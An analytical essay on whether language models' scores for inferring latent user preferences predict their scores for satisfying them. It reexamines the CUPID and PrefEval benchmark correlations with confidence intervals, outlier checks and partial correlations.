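# Does the ability to infer user preferences predict the ability to satisfy them? Evidence from personalised language models

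## What it means to infer a preference and to satisfy it

A personalised language model adapts its responses to the person using it. Chat assistants mostly do this by drawing on earlier conversations, which they either reread in full or consult through a memory feature that stores notes about the user. People seldom state everything they want in each request, so the model also needs to know their latent preferences, meaning what they want from the response but have not stated in the current request. Preference inference means working out these preferences from earlier interactions. Preference satisfaction is how well the finished response meets the user's actual preferences. How well a model's score on inference predicts its score on satisfaction is an empirical question, even though the two sound like parts of one skill.

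*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from simulated conversation histories, gives the example of a researcher who uses a chat assistant to polish papers. When the co-author is Dr. Chen, the researcher wants the text to focus on classical methods, because of past disagreements. When the co-author is Dr. Park, who has argued for computational methods, the researcher wants the text to embrace those. The new request names the co-author and asks for help with the writing but doesn't mention methods, so the only clues to the preference are in the feedback the researcher gave in earlier sessions.

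### From old conversations to a judged response

Suppose the new request concerns the paper with Dr. Chen. The assistant must first find the relevant past sessions. A CUPID history contains eight sessions, and only two show the preference that now applies. If a model uses a session about Dr. Park and concludes that the researcher wants computational methods, it has inferred a preference that the researcher does hold but that doesn't apply to this request.

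The model must then extract the preference from hints, because CUPID's simulated users complain about what went wrong in a draft without stating the rule behind the complaint. For example, the model has to infer "focus on classical methods when Dr. Chen is involved" from a remark such as "this leans rather heavily on the simulations". Kim and colleagues found a kind of failure they call shallow inference, in which the model offers something already in the request or something anybody would want, such as clear prose.

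The model must then decide whether the preference applies to the current request, because an accurate preference can be irrelevant. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user who enjoys a lively home full of guests asks for help choosing a Valentine's Day gift for a moody cat, and the fondness for guests has no bearing on the gift. Likewise, Dr. Chen's views on method don't matter if the researcher only wants the reference list put in alphabetical order. A model can also make the opposite mistake and leave a relevant preference unused because the user didn't ask for it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, treat the initiative to use a preference as a separate capability from inferring it, retrieving it from a long conversation and following it. Their example is a user who mentions disliking jazz and later asks what to do in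 New Orleans.

Even after all this has gone well, the model can fail when it writes the response. Zhao and colleagues record responses that acknowledge the correct preference and then contradict it. For the researcher, the draft might open with a statement that it will emphasise the classical methods, followed by three paragraphs on neural networks.

Finally, the response has to be judged. Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. CUPID's judge, GPT-4o, receives the request, the response, the true preference and a checklist that breaks the preference into parts, and it returns a score from 1 to 10. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.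 It also lists known faults, such as a tendency to favour text the judge itself generated. A satisfaction score is therefore an estimate, made without the user's own rating of the response.

An inference test measures an early step in this sequence. CUPID, for example, has the model state the user's likely preference in one sentence of at most 30 words, then compares that sentence with the true preference. A satisfaction test measures only the final response, which also depends on whether the model decides to apply the preference and how well it writes. CUPID's writing prompt partly prompts that decision by telling the model to consider what the user may prefer. Even a model that can state the preference when asked may not have worked it out while drafting. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests both recall and behaviour on the same preference, because testing only recall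 leaves open whether the information changes behaviour, and testing only behaviour leaves open whether a good response was a coincidence.

### Three claims in one word

Across ten models, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.764 between inference scores and satisfaction scores, which they take to suggest that inference "underpins" personalisation. A Pearson correlation like this one measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A value of 1 means that every point lies on one rising line, 0 means there is no linear trend, and −1 means that every point lies on one falling line. The correlation does not measure how steep the line is or show what causes the relationship.

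"Underpins" could mean at least three things here, and they need different evidence.

The claim could mean that inference scores predict satisfaction scores. The right kind of evidence for this is a correlation between the two scores across a good number of models, preferably including some that were not used to find the pattern. If the claim holds, a developer can run the inference test and skip the satisfaction test, which takes more resources, at least when ranking models. The developer doesn't need to know why the two scores are correlated.

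The claim that inference predicts satisfaction could mean that better inference causes better satisfaction. To test this, an experimenter has to vary the accuracy of the inferred preferences while keeping the request and the model that writes the response the same. Some systems make this fairly easy. In *POPI* (2025), one language model turns evidence about the user into a written summary of preferences and another uses the summary to write the response, so an experimenter could replace the summary without changing the second model. Comparing ten different models is a poor substitute because they differ in many ways besides inference.

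The claim that inference predicts satisfaction could also mean that inference is enough, so that a model that has inferred the right preference will satisfy it. One way to test this is to take the preferences that a model states correctly and count how many its responses satisfy. Another is to use an oracle preference setting, where the experimenter gives the model the true preference and the model only has to follow it. Success in an oracle setting is somewhat weaker support, because a preference placed directly in the prompt is hard to miss, while the model still has to apply one from an old conversation at the right moment.

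One of these claims can be true while another is false. Inferring preferences could help a model satisfy them without being enough on its own, just as a drug can cure some patients but not all. Inference could also predict satisfaction without causing it, if a third factor such as general capability raised both scores. Causation without prediction is less intuitive, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen.

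### How inference and use combine

Treat each inference as right or wrong and each preference as satisfied or not. This simplifies matters, since CUPID gives partial credit on both tests, but it makes the structure visible. Let s be the share of preferences that a model's responses satisfy. Then

s = k·u + (1 − k)·g

The inference rate, k, is the share of cases in which the model has the right preference. The use rate, u, is the share of those correctly inferred preferences that the response then satisfies. The remaining term covers the 1 − k of cases where inference failed, and the unaided satisfaction rate, g, is the share of those in which the response meets the preference anyway. For example, if the researcher's paper concerns a topic where any competent draft would dwell on classical methods, the model gets credit for doing so without having learned anything about Dr. Chen.

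The formula only sorts cases into two groups and counts the successes in each; it is not a theory of how language models work. Feng and colleagues do the same sorting in their experiment, placing each preference in one of four groups: the model passes both tests, only the recall test, only the behaviour test, or neither. Their utilization rate is the size of the first group divided by the combined size of the first and second, which is u with recall standing in for inference. Dividing the size of the third group by the combined size of the third and fourth gives g.

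Educational researchers model students with an equation of the same form. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the chance of a correct answer as the chance that the student has mastered the skill and doesn't slip, plus the chance that the student hasn't mastered it and guesses right. In those terms, g is the guessing rate and u is one minus the slip rate.

Rearranging the formula gives

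s = g + k·(u − g)

so each unit of improvement in k raises s by u − g, provided that u and g stay put. If a model uses 80% of the preferences it infers and satisfies 10% of the others by luck, ten extra percentage points of inference buy seven points of satisfaction. If it uses only 40%, they buy three. If u equals g, they buy nothing. The proviso deserves some suspicion, because the preferences that a model learns to infer last may be the subtle ones, and those could be harder to act on too.

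In these terms, better inference causes better satisfaction when u is greater than g, and inference is enough when u is close to 1. Whether k predicts s across models is a different sort of question, because u and g can change from one model to the next. Take two invented models and 100 preferences:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Inference rate, k | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Use rate, u | 0.4 | 0.8 |
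| Unaided satisfaction rate, g | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inferred and satisfied | 32 | 40 |
| Not inferred but satisfied | 2 | 5 |
| Share satisfied, s | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Model A infers preferences much better than model B, but B satisfies more of them. Even with perfect inference (k = 1), A would satisfy only 0.40 of the preferences, still fewer than B. If A's use rate rose to 0.8 and its inference stayed the same, it would satisfy 0.66. Better inference does cause better satisfaction in both models, because u is well above g, but ranking the two models by inference score would put them in the wrong order for satisfaction.

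So k predicts s across models only if differences in u and g do not cancel the gain from a higher k. When g is the same for every model, s exceeds g by k(u − g), so a model with twice the inference rate of another has no higher s if its gap between u and g is half as wide. This is possible, but it would be a little surprising as a general pattern, because models that are good at reading conversations are usually good at following instructions as well. We should therefore expect a positive correlation most of the time, so finding one doesn't settle much about whether better inference causes better satisfaction.

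### Across models and within one model

The CUPID figure is a model-level correlation, in which each point is one model's average score. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) calls the same procedure system-level correlation and describes it as averaging each model's scores over all the test samples, then correlating the averages. An item-level association concerns individual cases within one model, and whether the preferences it infers correctly are the same ones its responses satisfy. In the formula, this association is the gap u − g.

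Averaging discards this information. For example, three models could have inference rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each could satisfy preferences at the same rate as it infers them, whether or not it has inferred the preference in question. Then u and g would be equal within each model, and the model-level correlation would be 1 even though inferring a preference made no difference to satisfying it in any of the models.

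Statisticians call the general problem the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of an epidemiological study, illustrates it with 16 made-up individuals in four groups. The group means of two variables correlate at 0.998, but the correlation across the 16 individuals is −0.07. Within each group, individuals with higher values of one variable tend to have lower values of the other.

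In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) cite a similar result from research on conversational systems. The system-level rank correlation was perfect, but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. They recommend checking agreement on individual labels as well as at the system level. The equivalent check for personalisation is to record whether the model inferred each preference and whether it satisfied that same preference, before averaging the results.

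## Two benchmarks that found a correlation

Kim and colleagues presented CUPID in 2025 at COLM, a conference on language modelling. The benchmark has 756 test cases built from 252 invented users. Each case has a new request and eight earlier chat sessions between the same user and an assistant. The eight sessions total about 8,200 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Language models wrote nearly all of this text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the users, their preferences and their requests, and two other models then role-played the conversations. Synthetic data let Kim and colleagues control how often each preference comes up and make sure the sessions contain enough evidence to infer it. They acknowledge that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

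### Users whose preferences depend on the situation

For each user, the pipeline lists eight things in that person's life, such as a colleague, a piece of software or a weekly meeting, and attaches a preference to each. One user, a high school chemistry teacher, wants slides for his regular classes built around visual demonstrations and animations, with detailed notes hidden in the file for absent students. For his advanced class, he wants full written explanations with only small diagrams in the corners. Kim and colleagues wanted preferences this specific so that a model couldn't guess them from general knowledge.

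Every user has one contradictory pair like this, and also one preference that reverses partway through the history. From these, Kim and colleagues made three cases per user:

- In a Consistent case, two of the eight sessions involve the same thing as the new request (say, slides for the regular class) and show the preference that applies. The other six are about unrelated matters.
- A Contrastive case also has two sessions that show the right preference, but two more show the opposite preference for something similar, such as slides for the advanced class.
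- In a Changing case, four sessions involve the regular class. The teacher wants one thing in the first two and the opposite in the last two, and the model should follow the later preference.

The user reveals a preference only through feedback. GPT-4o plays the user and opens with a request that mentions the regular class but leaves out the preference. It then scores each reply from 1 to 10 against the preference and keeps giving feedback until a reply earns a 10. Each feedback message can hint at only one unmet part of the preference, except the last, which alludes to anything still unmentioned. Kim and colleagues chose a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the assistant because it would need more correcting and so draw out more hints. Real users are less thorough, and many would give up after the second bad draft or fix the slides themselves, so CUPID's histories probably contain better evidence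 than a deployed assistant would get.

To check the data, Kim and colleagues recruited 252 annotators through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. GPT-4o first picked out the messages that might express each preference, and two annotators then judged whether those messages hinted at every part of it. They also checked that the new request did not give the preference away. The researchers rewrote parts of about 9% of the cases as a result. The annotators rated the realism of the requests at 4.08 out of 5 on average. These checks confirm that the clues are present, but nobody measured how well a person could infer the preferences from them.

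The model receives the same history and request in two separate tasks. In the inference task, it states the user's preference in a sentence, after a warning that incorrect details will lower its score. In the generation task, it writes the response. Kim and colleagues also ran two easier versions. One removes the irrelevant sessions, so the model doesn't have to work out which conversations matter. The other, an oracle preference setting, supplies the true preference.

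Every CUPID case has a preference that the response should follow. *PairPref* (2026), a later benchmark, says that CUPID tests which preference belongs to the current context, whereas PairPref tests whether a model should apply a known preference at all.

### How a sentence becomes a score

To grade an inferred preference, GPT-4o splits the true preference into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 2.9 on average, and does the same to the sentence the model wrote. It then scores each item on one list by how fully the other preference covers it, giving 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

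Take the chemistry teacher's regular class. The true preference might split into three items:

1. The slides prioritise visual demonstrations and animations.
2. They include detailed hidden notes.
3. The teacher can reveal the notes for absent students.

Suppose a model answers that the teacher wants slides centred on demonstrations and animations, with brief notes, comparisons to sport and a quiz at the end. This answer splits into four items. The focus on demonstrations and animations matches fully (1), the brief notes match partially (0.5), and the sport comparisons and the quiz don't match (0 each).

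Precision is the average over the model's own items, so it falls when the model adds things that the user never wanted:

precision = (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375

Recall is the average over the true items, so it falls when the model misses things. The first true item scores 1, the second scores 0.5 and the third scores 0:

recall = (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5

The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values:

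F1 = 2 × 0.375 × 0.5 / (0.375 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

CUPID reports these scores out of 100, so this answer would get 43, the same as GPT-4o's average. A score in that range can therefore mean that a model understood the main point but added guesses, or that it gave some very good answers and some useless ones. The published F1 figures don't distinguish between these cases. A calculation from the published table shows that they match the harmonic mean of each model's average precision and average recall, to within rounding.

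GPT-4o is a reasonable grader for this. Kim and colleagues compared its matches with human ratings on 230 preference-checklist pairs. Its agreement with the majority human rating was 0.769 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among the individual human raters was only 0.467, so the "partially covered" label seems somewhat subjective.

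Scoring is simpler for the generation task, where GPT-4o gives a single mark from 1 to 10. It first comments on each checklist item and is told to ignore everything else, so a dull set of slides with the right animations and hidden notes can get full marks.

The two scores also differ in how they penalise wrong preferences. A model that states one correct preference and three wrong ones gets a lower precision score, but a response that acts on all four loses no points unless the wrong ones interfere with the right one.

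### Ten models on both tasks

Kim and colleagues tested ten models. In the table, the last column is the score in the oracle preference setting.

| Model | Inference F1 (0–100) | Generation score (1–10) | Generation score, true preference given (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 7.16 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 7.68 | 9.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 6.47 | 9.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 5.78 | 9.41 |
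| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 44.4 | 6.54 | 9.43 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 6.46 | 9.20 |
| o3-mini | 39.5 | 6.76 | 9.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.9 | 6.14 | 8.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2 | 4.93 | 8.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 4.76 | 7.36 |

The Pearson correlation between the first two columns of scores is 0.764, with a p-value of 0.010. If the two abilities were unrelated, about one in every hundred samples of ten models would have a correlation at least this strong. The different treatment of extra material hardly affects the result, since the correlation recalculated from the published table is 0.75 with precision alone and 0.74 with recall alone.

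Kim and colleagues base their claim that inference "underpins" personalisation on both the correlation and the last column. Almost every model writes a satisfying response when given the true preference, so the researchers attribute the low ordinary scores to poor inference rather than poor writing.

They also propose using the inference task as a cheaper proxy for the generation task, which is the one that matters, and recommend running CUPID on inference alone. To cut the cost further, they trained a small model, PrefMatcher-7B, to do the matching in place of GPT-4o. Across the ten models, the inference scores it assigns correlate with GPT-4o's at 0.997.

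This recommendation makes two substitutions, and the evidence is much stronger for the first. Using PrefMatcher-7B instead of GPT-4o as the grader barely changes the scores. Using the inference task instead of the generation task changes what the model has to do, and the evidence for this substitution is the correlation of 0.764. Kim and colleagues point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in inference while DeepSeek-R1 came first in generation, so someone who used inference scores to choose the best model for generation would have chosen the wrong one.

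Kim and colleagues found little sign that models do better on data from their own family. They checked because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the CUPID data, which might have given its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an unfair advantage. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o each wrote a small new dataset based on the 64 users that were hardest for the models, and the original CUPID cases stood in for a dataset by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues then tested all three models on all three datasets. The models ranked in the same order as in the main benchmark, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead in inference and DeepSeek-R1 ahead in generation. This makes it less likely that inference and generation have different leaders because of an accident of one dataset.

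Eight of the ten models had their best inference scores on Changing cases, which is surprising because a preference that has reversed should be hard to follow. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the position of the relevant sessions. Models did better when these came near the end of the history, as they usually do in Changing cases. All ten models also wrote their best responses on Changing cases. DeepSeek-R1, however, had its lowest inference score on these cases (47.4, against 51.9 on Consistent ones) and its highest generation score (8.21, against 7.50). So even in a benchmark where the two abilities correlate, a model may infer preferences best on one type of case and satisfy them best on another.

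Kim and colleagues tested model versions released between mid-2024 and February 2025, so by December 2026 even the newest was almost two years old. Their finding that no model reached 50% precision or 65% recall applies to models from that period. The correlation could still hold for newer models, but it would weaken if they all scored near the top of one test while still differing on the other, which might happen as models improve.

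### How the inferences failed

To see why the inference scores were so low, Kim and colleagues read 50 bad answers from DeepSeek-R1 and 50 from Llama 3.1 405B. All had F1 scores below 20, which is roughly the bottom quarter. They sorted each answer under one kind of error:

| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference taken from the wrong context | 86% | 40% |
| Shallow inference | 10% | 50% |
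| Right idea, but too vague | 2% | 6% |
| Preference with no basis in the history | 2% | 4% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers. It used the earlier sessions but tended to pick the wrong ones. For the chemistry teacher, that would mean reporting what he wants for his advanced class. Llama was more likely to work from the request and state something obvious, such as that slides for a chemistry class should explain the chemistry clearly.

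Very few of the bad answers were entirely made up. Most of DeepSeek-R1's described something the user does want, but in a different situation, so the difficulty lies more in deciding which feedback is relevant than in understanding it. Consistent with this, removing the irrelevant sessions raised inference scores by around 20 points or more for nearly every model.

These percentages describe only the worst answers that two models gave on the inference task. Kim and colleagues did not sort the bad responses in the same way, so we cannot tell from their analysis how often a poor response followed from a poor inference, and how often the model inferred the preference correctly but failed to use it.

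### Choosing an answer and writing one

Zhao and colleagues had reported a similar correlation earlier in 2025, in the paper that introduced the PrefEval benchmark. PrefEval has 1,000 distinct pairs of a preference and a query, each in three forms, for a total of 3,000. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In another form, the user reveals it by accepting or rejecting options that the assistant offers. In the hardest form, the user mentions it in passing, in a single sentence of a four-to-eight-turn conversation about something else.

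The preferences concern everyday matters such as travel, shopping and entertainment, across 20 topics. Zhao and colleagues wrote the queries so that a generic answer, such as a list of popular New Orleans sights for somebody who dislikes jazz, would probably violate the preference. They inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation from real chats between the preference and the query, so a model can fail simply because the preference is a long way back.

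PrefEval also has two tasks. In the writing task, the model answers the query freely, and Claude 3 Sonnet judges the response by answering four yes-or-no questions: whether it violates the user's preference, whether it acknowledges that preference, whether it makes up a preference the user doesn't have, and whether it is helpful. A response passes if it is helpful and doesn't violate the preference. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of these evaluations by hand and found errors in 5%.

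In the choice task, the model must pick which of four possible answers to the query fits the preference. The other three conflict with it. A program can check the chosen letter, so the task needs no judge.

Zhao and colleagues compared choosing the right option with writing an acceptable response, across six models, five prompting methods and twelve lengths of conversation. The methods were asking the question plainly, adding a reminder about the user's preferences, having the model criticise and rewrite its first answer, showing it worked examples, and retrieving the five past exchanges most similar to the query. Each data point is the average over all 20 topics for one combination of model, method and length. The correlation between the two tasks was 0.73. Like Kim and colleagues, they suggest using the choice task as a proxy for the writing task because it takes fewer resources.

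That figure is close to CUPID's 0.764, but each point in CUPID's correlation is a different model, whereas a full grid in PrefEval would have 360 points (6 × 5 × 12), all from the same six models. Anything that makes both tasks harder, such as another 50,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, adds to PrefEval's correlation even if the models that are better at choosing are no better at writing.

The six models are also older than most of those tested in CUPID. They are Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku (February and March 2024), two Mistral models and two Llama 3 models. Zhao and colleagues tested a few newer models, including o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but left them out of the correlation.

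More importantly, choosing an option requires less inference than stating a preference. In CUPID's inference task, the model has to produce the preference from only the history and the request, whereas the options in a multiple-choice question reveal most of the relevant considerations. If three options for an evening in New Orleans involve jazz and one doesn't, they show that jazz may be the issue before the model has recalled anything about the user. The model then only has to recognise whether the user likes jazz. The choice-task scores that Zhao and colleagues publish also come from the explicit form, where the user has already said "I don't like jazz" at the start of the conversation. This form tests whether the model can find and apply a stated preference, which requires very little inference.

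Sometimes a model can work out even more from the answer options. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced RealPref, a benchmark with 1,300 preferences from 100 invented users. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the multiple-choice questions without any conversation history to show what the users wanted. It got 56.3% right, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

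They suspect that the model was picking the odd one out. For a user who avoids routine gym workouts because she finds them monotonous, the three wrong options are fitness classes, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule, and the right one is dancing at community events. When they turned the multiple-choice options into true-or-false questions, so that the model saw only one at a time, its score without the history fell to 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. PrefEval's choice task also pairs one right option with three that conflict with the preference, so it may well have the same weakness.

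### Later and looser evidence

Guo and colleagues also offer a rough check on newer models. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same queries as multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions and open requests for advice. The models ranked similarly in each format, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini led the others by much more in open writing than in the multiple-choice test, where the scores were close together. A multiple-choice test may therefore rank models about right while badly understating how much they differ. A similar ranking of seven models is weaker evidence than a correlation coefficient, and again nobody asked the models to state the preference.

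*SocialPersona* (2026) is closer to CUPID's comparison. Six models each build a profile of a user's interests from a social media timeline. In three of the four test settings, the model then writes its reply from that profile alone. The paper reports 18 correlations between profile accuracy and dialogue quality, of which 16 are positive. The relationship was stronger for the methods that compress the timeline most.

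This is what one would expect from the design. If the model has only the profile to go on, it can include an interest missing from the profile only by luck. An assistant that can reread the old conversations, as in CUPID's generation task, can pick up a preference while drafting even if it would have stated it wrongly when asked. The quality score also averages in fluency, which a model can achieve without knowing anything about the user. That may help explain why two of the 18 correlations were not positive, even under conditions that favoured a positive correlation.

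## What a correlation across ten models can and cannot show

CUPID's tables contain enough detail to test the correlation of 0.764 that Kim and colleagues found. Unless otherwise noted, the correlations and intervals below for CUPID were calculated from those tables, not reported by Kim and colleagues. The scores in the tables are rounded, but this makes little difference because recalculating the main correlation from them gives 0.765.

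### How much ten models can settle

Ten other models would have given a somewhat different correlation. A confidence interval estimates how different it could be. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the likely errors around a high value are lopsided, so the standard method first stretches the scale with the Fisher transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The Fisher transformation converts r = 0.764 to z = 1.006. The standard error of z depends only on the number of models, n, and equals 1/√(n − 3), or 0.378 for ten models. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.265 to 1.747, which corresponds to correlations from 0.26 to 0.94.

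Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. At the bottom of the interval, inference scores would account for about 7% of the variation in generation scores, and at the top for nearly 90%. There is probably some positive relationship, but we can't tell from ten models whether it is weak or almost perfect. The same correlation across 50 models would have an interval of 0.62 to 0.86.

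Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because the method assumes that the models are independent draws from a larger population. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that language models are not independent, because developers build each one to improve on its predecessors and train them on overlapping text from the internet. CUPID's ten models include two Claude models, two Gemini models and two OpenAI models.

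Mistral 7B also has a large influence on the result. A Pearson correlation is calculated by multiplying each model's difference from the average on one score by its difference from the average on the other, adding up the products, and rescaling the total. Mistral is 14.6 points below average on inference and 1.5 below on generation, and its product makes up 44% of the total. Without Mistral, the correlation is 0.63 (p ≈ 0.07). Removing any other single model leaves it between 0.74 and 0.83.

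The same problem arises in machine translation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) repeatedly sampled ten translation systems and found correlations above 0.97 for every metric whenever the sample included one extreme system. Removing an outlier can also raise a correlation, so it is best to report the figures with and without it. Mistral's scores are not mistakes, and they belong in the calculation if the question is whether an inference test can distinguish a small model from a large one. The correlation across the other nine models is more relevant to a developer choosing between strong models.

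A rank correlation is less sensitive to extreme values because it uses only the order of the models. Mistral comes last on both tasks, but it counts as one place below Llama 3.1 405B, however large the gap between their scores. The rank correlation is 0.76 with all ten models and 0.67 without Mistral, so Mistral alone does not account for the relationship.

Someone who wants to use inference as a proxy may find it more useful to know how often the inference test picks the better of two models. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) discusses this measure as an alternative to correlation. In CUPID, the model with the higher inference score also has the higher generation score in 36 of the 45 pairs, compared with about half expected by chance.

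Seven of the nine exceptions involve o3-mini, which ranks seventh in inference and third in generation, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranks fourth in inference and eighth in generation. Perhaps o3-mini has an unusually high use rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an unusually low one, but average scores can't confirm that.

### Why 360 points are not 360 models

Using PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 that seems to rest on much more data, a full grid of 360 points. The 95% interval would run from 0.68 to 0.77 if all 360 points were independent, but from −0.20 to 0.97 if they were worth only six independent points, one per model. The appropriate interval lies somewhere between the two.

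The points are not independent. Each model contributes 60 points, which share that model's peculiarities. Every point is also an average over the same 20 topics, so an oddity in the questions affects all of them. Points at neighbouring conversation lengths add little new information. For example, one model chose the right option 53% of the time with both 71,000 and 84,000 tokens of conversation.

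*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example of how much pooling different conditions can raise a correlation. An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. When the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

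Conversation length could have the same effect in PrefEval as the prompt does in Landesberg's data. Testing whether models that choose well also write well would require comparing the six models at the same conversation length and with the same prompting method, which would leave only six data points per comparison.

### Does the ability to follow a preference matter?

Kim and colleagues take the high scores in the oracle preference setting as evidence that generation scores are "not tied to response generation capabilities".

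The ten models average 6.27 out of 10 in the ordinary generation task and 9.14 when given the user's true preference. This is good evidence that an inability to write fitting responses does not explain most of the points they lose on average in the ordinary task.

Across the ten models, the ordinary generation score correlates with the oracle score at 0.79, about as strongly as it correlates with the inference score. So the differences between models in ordinary generation are probably related to their ability to follow a preference.

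The correlation between inference and oracle scores is 0.81, at least as high as the correlation between inference and ordinary generation. Inference scores therefore predict success in the oracle setting, which needs no inference, about as well as they predict success in ordinary generation, which does need it.

One way to separate these relationships is a partial correlation. It measures how closely two quantities go together after removing what a third one predicts about each. Call the inference score I, the generation score G and the oracle score O, and rescale each to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of I from O is then r(IO) × O, and the best prediction of G is r(GO) × O. Subtracting the predictions leaves two remainders:

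I − r(IO) × O and G − r(GO) × O

Multiplying the remainders and averaging over the models gives r(IG) − r(IO) × r(GO). The variances of the remainders are 1 − r(IO)² and 1 − r(GO)². The correlation between the remainders is therefore

partial r = (r(IG) − r(IO) × r(GO)) / √((1 − r(IO)²) × (1 − r(GO)²))

With CUPID's values:

partial r = (0.765 − 0.814 × 0.790) / √((1 − 0.814²) × (1 − 0.790²)) ≈ 0.122 / 0.356 ≈ 0.34

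Among models that are equally good at following a stated preference, those with better inference scores tend to have only slightly better generation scores. The p-value is about 0.37, and the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.42 to 0.82, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. If we instead hold inference constant, the partial correlation between the generation and oracle scores is 0.45, which is also not distinguishable from zero.

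| Calculation from CUPID's tables | All ten models | Without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and generation | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Inference and generation, by rank | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Generation and oracle score | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Inference and oracle score | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Inference and generation, oracle score held constant | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The partial correlation has weaknesses beyond the small number of models. Seven of the ten oracle scores lie between 9.20 and 9.72, so the adjustment depends on small differences near the top of the scale and on the two or three models further down. If the oracle score is a poor measure of the ability to follow preferences, holding it constant removes too little of that ability's effect. It could also remove too much, because GPT-4o scores both the generation and oracle responses on the same scale, and any bias in favour of a model would make the two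 scores look more closely related than they are. Inference may still matter, but I don't think CUPID's data can separate its effect from that of the ability to follow a preference.

### General capability as a common cause

General capability is the obvious explanation for why inference scores predict success at a task that needs no inference. Larger models with better training tend to be better at reading long conversations, following instructions and writing.

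This pattern is common among other benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, instruction following and paid professional work, among other things. CUPID's rank correlation of 0.76 is about what one would expect from two of these benchmarks picked at random. The comparison is rough, because a correlation also depends on how widely the models differ in ability.

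Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlated scores. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and it closely tracked the models' release dates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Both analyses use data from the same leaderboard, which makes their agreement less impressive.

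*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests. Zhu recounts that when Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's scale predicts, the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So scale explains some of the correlation between benchmarks, but much of it remains.

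A closer comparison comes from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models that solve problems well also judge answers well. Eleven models answered mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, and each then compared its own answers with those of other models. The judging score counted only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Solving and judging correlated at 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 on factual questions and 0.899 in programming. CUPID's 0.764 falls within this range, so two related tasks can correlate this strongly across models even when neither involves personalisation.

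A high correlation between recognising and producing good work doesn't mean that models are equally good at both. If every model's generation score fell by three points, the correlation would stay the same. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh et al., 2024) examined which features of a text, such as length or fit with the source's intent, made people and models rate it more highly. When the models chose between two existing responses, the best model's ranking of these features correlated with the human ranking at 0.822. When the models had to write responses deserving different scores, the highest correlation was 0.289. The models tended to write longer text for a higher score, whereas people judging summaries cared most about the match in intent and formality. These are 2024 models, but the point about correlation doesn't depend on their age.

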